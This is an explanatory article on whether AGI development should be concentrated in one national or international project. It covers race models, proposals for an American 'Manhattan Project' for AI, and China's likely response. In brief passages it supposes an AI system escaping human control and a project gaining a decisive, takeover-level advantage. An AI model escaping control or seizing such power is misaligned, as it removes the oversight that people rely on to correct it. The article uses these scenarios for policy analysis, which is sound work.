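# Whether to Centralise AGI Development, and What That Means for an International AGI Project

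## What it means to centralise AGI development

Centralising the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) means reducing the number of independent projects that build the most advanced AI, in the extreme case to one. Several private companies now compete to build AGI. Some people want a single project to replace them, mostly because they expect competitors to skimp on safety, and some of those people want a group of governments to run that project. The main objection is that a small group in charge of the only project could gain control over decisions that many people and institutions now share.

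### Basic terms

Definitions of AGI vary in how demanding they are. Forethought, a research organisation that has written at length on centralisation, gives a demanding one in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people do, and do them more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time.

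Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that, of the technical inputs to AI, which also include data and algorithms, compute is the one governments can most easily control. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects. A large training run often needs thousands of them, and a few firms dominate key steps of their manufacture. Controlling compute is therefore the obvious way for a government to limit the number of projects. Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies them has the model, so a project can remain alone at the frontier only while it can protect its weights from theft.

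Much of the argument depends on what happens once AI does most AI research. Better AI would then speed up the research that produces better AI, and capability could rise very fast in a process called an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a scenario in which a large enough explosion quickly takes the first project from AGI to superintelligence. Unless others checked it in time, the project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. It might automate nearly the whole economy, quickly build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. Forethought calls this speculative. It depends on how fast progress goes, how long it lasts and how much the project can do without outside suppliers, all of which are unknown. If progress proved slow and competitors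 kept catching up within months, the number of projects would probably matter much less.

### The field in late 2026

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while in China dozens of companies, from Alibaba and ByteDance to DeepSeek, produce competitive models. According to the research group Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which performed significantly below the newest frontier models on the hacking tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary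 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The lag may grow. Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper China Daily reports a performance gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). That figure need not conflict with a lag of several months, since a small difference in performance can take months to close. No government has merged the American companies into one project, and no international AGI project exists.

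### Degrees of centralisation

The mildest forms of coordination, such as a joint slowdown, don't require companies to merge. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) want the American companies to slow down together if no deal with China is possible. They add that China's current lag is a poor guide to how such a slowdown would go, because part of China's capability derives from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). The relevant gap is the one that would exist once the Americans had slowed. A single American project that hoped to use its lead to proceed more cautiously would face the same uncertainty.

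Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) outlines two arrangements that go a little further. In the first, several projects would continue, but each would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. In the second, a single project would do only pre-training (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data) and safety testing. It would have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. These companies would compete for customers but would all depend on the single project for their models.

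In a more centralised arrangement, one organisation does all AGI development. A company could become the only developer at the frontier because its competitors ran out of money or sold out to it. A state could also run the only project itself, perhaps after nationalising a private company (taking ownership or full control of it). But heavy state involvement does not by itself reduce the number of projects. Forethought points out that a government can work with several developers at once through defence contracts and public-private partnerships.

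Most of the detailed arguments are about a single Western project, which would replace the competing AGI developers in the United States and allied countries but not those in China. Even with this "one project", the world would have at least two, and probably more because many Chinese companies build models. Only a worldwide project that every country joined, or at least didn't compete with, would reduce the number to one.

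### Centralised and international

The number of AGI projects is a separate matter from who governs them. An international AGI project is one that several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee. If the US government merged Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division into one federal laboratory, American development would be completely centralised, but no other country would have a say in it. A joint laboratory founded by Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea would be international, but if the American companies carried on as before, it would add one more competitor to the race. Forethought mentions a similar project, an "Airbus for AGI", which American allies could threaten to build in order to bargain for a share in a US-led project.

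Forethought's own proposal, Intelsat for AGI, would replace other frontier projects, because its members would ban all frontier training runs outside it. It is named after the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. Forethought thinks that most of the gains would come from two features. One is the monopoly created by centralising, which would let the developer slow down for a few months at a dangerous moment without a competitor overtaking it. The other is shared government of the project, which would check the leading country's ability to slide into dictatorship. The four allies' hypothetical laboratory would have neither feature, since it would still face pressure from competitors and its founders would have no vote on what the American companies did. A key detail in any proposal for a joint project is therefore how it treats training runs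 outside the project.

### Where the question came from

The limiting case of centralisation is a singleton, which Nick Bostrom (2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. The term is broader than world government, since it covers a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that enforced itself everywhere. A singleton also differs from a monopoly on AGI development. A single Western project with a Chinese rival would not be a singleton unless it went on to overpower that rival, and a world authority strong enough to be a singleton could allow a dozen competing laboratories.

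In Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems. They could avoid arms races and prevent a single state or elite from using a decisive technological lead to harm or dispossess everyone else. Bostrom adds that a singleton set up before anyone gains such a lead might share the benefits more fairly than one that grew out of it. The case for an international AGI project is very similar. But a singleton also exposes everyone to the same failure. When an ordinary state goes bad, its people can emigrate, other states can overtake it or intervene, and better-run societies offer a model for reform. None of this would help against a bad singleton, which might also be permanently stable.

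OpenAI was founded in 2015 to keep AI from being controlled by too few people. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the founders' emails, many of which became public through a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit structure through which the technology would belong to the world. In his draft of the public announcement, Musk wrote of ensuring that the power of digital intelligence "is not overly concentrated". The final text, reprinted the same day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", though the copy on OpenAI's website no longer includes the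 word "safely".

From the start, the plan to found another competitor left open who would control that competitor if it won. In the same announcement, OpenAI (2015) hoped to become a leading institution that would put a good outcome for all above its own interest. Altman had earlier proposed that five people should decide how to use the technology where the good of the world was unclear. In September 2017, two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk that the company's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that the structure then under negotiation would give him a path to absolute control over AGI.

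In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever called for coordination among the leading developers and gave two examples of how it might work: major governments could set up a project that many current efforts would join, or everyone could agree to limit how much frontier AI capability grows each year. They also expected the world to need an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would oversee separate projects internationally without merging them. Sastry and colleagues (2024) included a joint AI "megaproject" among the policy options they explored, but they disagreed about which options would be desirable and warned that controls on compute could themselves centralise power.

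### Whether it is desirable and whether it can be avoided

Bostrom distinguished whether a singleton would be good from whether one was likely to form. He thought a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that one would more likely than not form eventually. The same distinction applies to AGI projects. Training costs, a runaway lead or a government takeover might leave only one project, whether or not anyone thought that was a good idea, and a merger that would make everyone safer might still fail because governments or companies refused to join.

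People who think centralisation is inevitable often argue for setting up a good version of it early. Forethought's 2024 note agrees that this would follow if centralisation were inevitable, but denies that it is. Its best guess is that several projects can survive, and that a single Western project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. The note gives different reasons for these two claims, so either could be wrong without the other. If a single project were unavoidable, the danger of concentrated power would be just as great, and the remaining choices would be about who governs the project and under what limits. If several projects can survive, that alone is no reason to keep them, and anyone who thinks a single project would be safer would have to work to bring it about.

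Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) sets out to assess how desirable an international project is and what the best feasible version would look like. Forethought notes that the project's desirability depends on the realistic alternatives. An international project would put more constraints on any single country than a project run by the US government alone. Forethought tentatively favours an international project, but one of its main hesitations is that such a project would concentrate power compared with regulated private companies. Whether people see an international project as spreading or concentrating power will therefore depend on whether they expect the US government to take over AGI development or companies to go on competing.

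## Models of how the number of developers affects safety

Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of the race to AGI to examine the worry that competitors will skimp on safety. In most of these models, having more competitors makes a disaster more likely. A simpler argument for having fewer projects, which applies even if nobody races, is that each extra project is another chance for someone to make a fatal mistake.

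### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and it does so with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety.

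A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for "enmity", or how much each team minds losing. It ranges from 0, where the teams don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum µ determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. If µ is 10, that extra point rarely makes up for a lack of skill, but if µ is 0.5, it outweighs any difference in skill.

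The paper then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The result depends on what the teams know.

If no team knows any capability, even its own, they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team then cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team gains εse/µ. But a disaster is also more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en) if µ is less than en. If µ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety. Extra teams lower safety because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI riskier.

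If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams take fewer precautions to stay competitive. The chance of disaster is 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when µ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

If every team's capability is public, the leader's choice of safety depends on its capability advantage over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would give it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. Staying behind would give it (1 − e)s. These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so Δ/e is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the second team an incentive to overtake. When µ is at least e, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

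The table applies these formulas to µ = 2, where a team can make up for a skill gap of half the range by being completely reckless.

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Going from five teams to two greatly reduces the risk. Halving enmity while keeping all five teams reduces it somewhat less, but still substantially. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could lower enmity by building trust, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging.

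However, having more teams is sometimes safer. With µ = 10, e = 1 and private information, the risk is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Skill matters so much in this case that only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

In this model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety, because the only downside of precautions is a worse position in the race. We therefore can't use the model to predict how careful a real monopolist would be.

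### What later models change

In the table, risk tends to rise as the teams learn more. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that this result depends on how much luck affects who wins. In its model, two states develop a dangerous military technology, and the one with the higher score doesn't always win. If their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0 the winner is random, so neither state gains by neglecting safety. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

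In this model, public information leads states to compete less when they discover they are far apart, but to cut safety sharply when they discover they are close. In an example with high enmity, the second effect makes public information more dangerous than private information when m is above about 6. Below that, public information is safer, because luck plays a larger part and a state gains less by cutting corners.

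The race for the atomic bomb illustrates how decisiveness can change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the remaining work would take, and greatly increased its funding. If AGI development follows the same course, openness between rival projects would help most in the early stages and might become dangerous near the end. But Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is hard to measure, so it is difficult to know how high it is for AI now.

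In some models of a race, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. This is probably closer to AI, since a company in third place still trains powerful models. In these models, the more the loser's precautions matter, the higher the risk, because each side gets less of the benefit of its own caution. But some laggards may hold back. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a state that is behind won't use a risky technology before catching up if it is not very capable, or if the rivalry is only moderately hostile. Merging the project of such a laggard into a larger one would remove little risk.

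These models of states take the number of competitors as given. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how industry structure matters when firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic if it arrives. When the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. In this model, consolidation improves welfare only in some environments.

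Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the effect. Each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. Slower progress gives safety research more time, but it also delays the lab's profits and may let a rival win the market. In equilibrium, a lab accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up over the whole period) by at least

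Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly winning depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term contains N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second term reflects the incentive to win the prize. With three labs, Gan's parameter values give a threshold of 8.3 percentage points of hazard per month. If one rule set the same pace for every lab, the threshold would be r alone, or 0.25 percentage points.

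| Arrangement | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan assumes the 75%, taking it from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and chooses κ so that three racing labs spend half their compute on capability research. The model therefore doesn't estimate how dangerous AI is. If the three-lab risk is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, a large relative reduction but a much smaller one in percentage points.

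Merging all the labs into one (N = 1) removes the second term and lowers the threshold to r, as the common rule does. A single lab would therefore choose the same pace as three labs under a binding speed limit. A merger that left two labs racing would achieve much less than either of these, and so would one of the three labs adopting the slow pace alone. In that last case, the risk falls only to 57%, because the other two labs slow down only part of the way.

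In Gan's model, each lab picks one research share and keeps it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is intermediate, the firms might either race or pace themselves, and if it is high, pacing is the only equilibrium. Even a selfish firm will hold back if the danger is large enough, because a disaster would end its own profits.

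This result is the most serious challenge to the idea that competition inevitably leads to recklessness. But it requires the firms to understand the danger, and firms that underestimate it are the most likely to race. Secrecy also makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The model includes only two firms, so it doesn't show whether five firms would show the same restraint.

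### Each project as another chance of disaster

Suppose that nobody races, and that each of five projects has a 5% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five avoid it is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the total risk is about 23%. If all the risk comes from a shared cause, such as a flaw in a safety method that everyone uses, the projects fail or succeed together and the total risk stays at 5%. Reality is probably somewhere in between. If half of each project's risk is shared and half is independent, the total risk is about 14%.

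In this model, replacing five independent projects with one reduces the total risk if the merged project's own risk is below 23%. If the projects' risks have fully shared causes, merging helps only if the merged project is safer than each of the originals. The number of projects also isn't necessarily the number of risks taken, since one project that trains five dangerous models in a row may take as many as five projects that train one each.

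The calculation assumes that a single failure is enough for a catastrophe. If a system escaped control and other developers' AI could contain it, more projects would add some protection as well as risk.

The same arithmetic applies to errors of judgement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. This is the unilateralist's curse, and it arises even if every member is unbiased and wants what is best for the world.

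If each of N agents has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. In one of the paper's examples, the action's true value is −1 and the agents' errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that someone goes ahead is then about 16% with one agent, about 50% with four, and 58% with five. For AGI, the action might be training a model that most developers consider too dangerous.

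A single project would remove this problem, but merging alone isn't the best remedy. In this example, one director deciding alone would still have a 16% chance of error, while five independent experts deciding by majority vote would have only about a 3% chance. Most of the possible gain comes from combining several people's judgements, which separate developers could also do if they agreed to abide by a joint decision.

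Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that agents could correct for the curse by acting only when the expected benefit is well above zero. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* criticises the common belief that the curse affects even rational agents. But companies with a commercial interest in going ahead can't be relied on to make the correction. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends independent action in general. This defence is more convincing for ordinary products, which a company can withdraw, than for AI systems that humans could lose control of.

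The opposite problem arises when every member of a group has a veto, since the most pessimistic member can then block a good action. An international project that needed unanimous consent for each training run would avoid some reckless decisions but would also hold back too often.

### Would a single project be more careful?

Companies can get stuck in a race to the bottom even if all of them want to be careful. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company cuts its safety testing to release sooner, its competitors do the same, and all of them end up with less safety than they would like and roughly the same positions as before. Removing the competitors would remove this pressure, but a single project might still hurry because of a deadline from politicians, a rival abroad or impatient managers, and Forethought notes that teams inside it could race one another.

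Competition can also produce a race to the top on safety. Forethought suggests that companies might scrutinise their competitors' systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, and develop safer products to attract customers. A single project would lack these incentives, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice its mistakes. It could therefore choose a lower level of safety than a company with competitors would.

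How much customers push developers towards safety depends on the kind of harm. They can notice an unreliable model and switch to another, but they are less able to judge the risk of a rare catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many potential harms fall on third parties, which weakens companies' incentive to prevent them. It also warns that a company that delays a release for extra testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. Market pressure for safety is therefore likely to be weakest for the dangers most important to the case for centralising.

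*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants played a racing game in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

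Neither raising the maximum from 60% to 90% nor players' general attitude to risk made a significant difference to how often they chose the unsafe option. Both results contradicted the researchers' preregistered predictions. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it more when they were behind, but this effect was weaker and depended on how the researchers analysed the data. These patterns fit the race models, but they come from exploratory analysis. Players also never faced more than one opponent, and the setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

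Evidence about real developers is mostly indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several leading companies have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, so competition hasn't prevented all cooperation. However, evidence on how well these measures work over the long term is limited. Competition may also weaken the rules companies face. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

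In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. This suggests that the companies were moving faster than their leaders thought wise, as the race models predict. The evidence is weak, because such statements are easy to make and critics warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. It also doesn't show how much safety work the companies would have done with fewer competitors.

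Later that month Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal safety controls, a team to check that they work, an external auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. In Gan's model, requiring every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5% would lower the risk from 75% to 54%, even though the labs would respond by raising the share they spend on capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk would fall further if they didn't respond this way.

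## Proposals for a single American project and the likely response of rivals

The race models suggest that merging competitors could make them more careful, but the main aim of the best-known proposals for a single American project is to reach AGI before China does. This difference matters because China may respond to such a project by racing harder or trying to disable it.

### The two main proposals

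In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would be running an AGI project in some form by 2027 or 2028, once AI had become powerful enough to frighten officials. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

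Aschenbrenner thinks the AI companies, the big cloud providers and the government might form a joint venture, and that the researchers wouldn't necessarily become government employees. The Defense Department might deal with the venture much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. But superintelligence would be under a government chain of command, and the government would reserve its military uses. Companies could develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period was over.

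He mainly claims that such a project will happen, but he also thinks it is the best of several bad options. He doesn't want a company's chief executive to command what could be the most powerful weapon in the world, and he doubts that companies can protect their models from Chinese spies. He also expects regulation to be too slow when the situation is changing every week. A merged project could use some of its lead to work on safety, whereas separate companies would first have to agree to slow down together. He admits he isn't confident the government would do this well.

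In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea the top recommendation of its *2024 Report to Congress*. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. It called on Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Its definition of AGI is so demanding that the term nearly means superintelligence. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Defense Department would give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in a system that makes suppliers fill urgent government orders first.

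The recommendation doesn't mention a merger, a budget or who would control the finished AGI. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed it, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. Rival companies could share these contracts, so the recommendation doesn't require centralisation.

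Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged the risks but said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government. The freelance journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter criticised the Commission for urging a race based on "threadbare evidence".

Neither proposal has led to a merger. The Commission's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) didn't repeat the idea in the key recommendations it made public, although one key recommendation, on technology competition with China, is classified. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes much narrower AI proposals from the latest report, including independent security reviews of Chinese models in sensitive American uses and a rule to stop chip exports to China from reducing American supply.

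The Trump administration describes AI development as a national race but has left the companies separate. Its Genesis Mission began in November 2025 and brings together 15 federal agencies, companies, universities and national laboratories to use AI for science. In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) describes as a four-member team to coordinate Washington's AI efforts. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Aschenbrenner's prediction could still come true, since it extends to 2028.

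### How large a national project could get

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (July 2025), Berg and Ho of Epoch AI estimated how much compute a national project could use. They assumed that the government would start the project, pool the private sector's AI resources and spend about as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. In 2025 terms, that meant about $122 billion or $244 billion a year, respectively.

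They made the estimate in two ways. The simpler one starts with $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it for hardware. A dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ calculations per second in the first year and 30% more in each later year. The project then uses all its chips for a single training run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips achieve 40% of their maximum speed, but the project doubles that speed by using less precise arithmetic. The total number of calculations is

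0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × (2.44 × 10¹¹) × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

The other method projects the growth of Nvidia's sales to American customers. It gives the project the equivalent of 27 million H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) and about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations. Berg and Ho settled on an estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2027. This is about 10,000 times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and about 500 times the compute used to train the largest model when they wrote.

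The chips would need about 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City's average electricity use. Berg and Ho thought this was feasible, because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the government could use emergency powers to give the project priority. They were less sure about other obstacles. A war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply, and developers usually need time for smaller experiments before a much larger training run.

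Private spending has since overtaken the budget in this estimate. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) reports that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans total up to $740 billion, about three times the Apollo-sized budget. Not all of it is for AI, and the companies use many of their AI chips to serve customers instead of training models. Still, a government that wanted a much larger AI effort than the private one would now have to spend far more than the Apollo programme's share of GDP.

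A national project could therefore contribute mainly by consolidating existing resources. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling them would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. They compared this with a trend of fourfold annual growth in the compute used for the largest training runs. At that rate, a 4.5-fold increase takes ln 4.5/ln 4 ≈ 1.1 years, so pooling alone would bring larger training runs forward by about a year. It wouldn't necessarily bring AGI forward by a year, because progress also depends on new ideas, good data and experiments that take time.

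### A longer lead and more time to pause

Forethought describes how speeding up American development could make it safer. If the United States had a longer lead over China, it would have less reason to race and could pause for longer between human-level AI and superintelligence. Safety work would be especially valuable during that pause, because researchers could study the kind of system they were worried about and perhaps use it to help with the research.

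Suppose the leading American company would reach human-level AI in 24 months and China would reach it eight months later, a gap close to CAISI's estimate of the current one. If pooling compute in a single project saves six months, the American lead grows from eight months to 14. The project could then pause for a year and still be two months ahead. Without the project, the leading company could pause for only six months and keep the same lead over China, and it would also have to worry about its American competitors.

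But pooling could have other effects. In the table, China responds by speeding up its work by four months, and the merger delays the American project by five months through bureaucracy and lost innovation. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Case | US reaches human-level AI | China reaches it | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate American companies | Month 24 | Month 32 | 8 months |
| One project, with no side effects | Month 18 | Month 32 | 14 months |
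| China also speeds up | Month 18 | Month 28 | 10 months |
| The merger also slows the US project | Month 23 | Month 28 | 5 months |

If pooling saves g months, the merger's side effects delay the United States by b months, and China speeds up by c months, the American lead grows only when g is greater than b + c. In the last row, g is six months and b + c is nine, so the lead shrinks by three months.

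Even in the best case, pooling brings the American breakthrough forward by six months and leaves the date when China reaches human-level AI unchanged, so those six months come after the breakthrough instead of before it. This helps if safety research becomes much more productive once human-level AI exists, but is less useful if governments and researchers mainly need more time to prepare. If China speeds up in response, both countries will have human-level AI by month 28 instead of month 32, leaving everyone less time overall.

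### How China might respond

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote Forethought's note, expect China to speed up its AGI development if the United States merges its projects. In an online discussion of the note, they argued that the merger decision alone would affect China, even if American AI was no more capable than before. Chinese leaders would see that the United States considered AGI important enough to put all its resources into one project, and might conclude that the Americans meant to dominate them. They would then have more reason to build AGI quickly and to steal the American models.

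One commenter replied that this depends on why the United States merges its projects, since a merger to make AI safe would look less threatening than one to beat China. The response was that the purpose would matter, but that a merger to beat China was much more likely. American politicians already talk a great deal about beating China, and the Commission's recommendation and Aschenbrenner's proposal both fit this expectation.

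It is hard to know how much faster China could go. It has many AI companies, so pooling their compute might enlarge its largest project by a greater factor than in the United States. Forethought thinks China might also centralise more quickly and efficiently. But pooling doesn't produce new chips, and Forethought accepts that China may have too little compute to compete. China could also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

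A closed project could also slow China by giving Chinese developers less to copy. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on such copying. The American lead might then grow by more than it would from pooling compute alone, although other users would also lose access to the models.

A longer lead helps with safety only if the project's leaders are willing to use it. Forethought worries that a project founded to beat China would find it politically harder to pause, even with plenty of time to spare. The government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* already says, "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." A president who had used that race to justify a huge budget would find it awkward to announce a year's delay. Officials would also be unsure how long the lead was. Aschenbrenner imagines them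 considering a three-month delay because of ambiguous safety tests, just as they receive reports that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead.

The original Manhattan Project began because American leaders feared a German atomic bomb, but it continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. This suggests that removing the initial threat may not be enough to stop a large project near its goal. However, the United States was still at war with Japan, and one case doesn't prove that an AGI project would do the same.

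Separate companies can sometimes pause too. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. But competition could still push a company that pauses alone to resume. With a single project, fewer people would have to agree to a pause, but if they refused, no other American developer could set a better example.

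### Would one project be faster or slower?

Some people think a merger would slow American development so much that the gain from pooled compute would hardly matter. One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's note, apparently the AI researcher John Wentworth, called this the most important consideration and said the note had missed it.

Another participant asked whether centralisation had slowed the American nuclear programme. The commenter replied that the Manhattan Project was a poor comparison, because almost nobody in the West had been working on a bomb before it. The project therefore had almost no competing efforts to merge, whereas a merger in AI would remove the existing competition among well-funded companies.

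The commenter thought nuclear fusion was a better comparison. In the 1960s many fusion projects were under way and researchers were learning quickly. Then one group argued that the government should stop spreading its money over small experiments and build a very large tokamak, a doughnut-shaped reactor that confines hot fuel with magnets. This group won most of the funding for about half a century, and progress became very slow. On this account, there may be better designs that nobody found because there was no money to look for them.

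A critic replied that this reverses cause and effect. Fusion may have become centralised because it was difficult and expensive, and the recent boom in fusion companies may owe more to better magnets, electronics and manufacturing than to competition. These advances weren't available in the 1960s. A defender of the analogy answered that some had been available for decades. Researchers could have tried newer superconductors in tokamaks in the 1990s, for example, and the defender estimated that about half of today's fusion companies use other designs that date from the 1960s.

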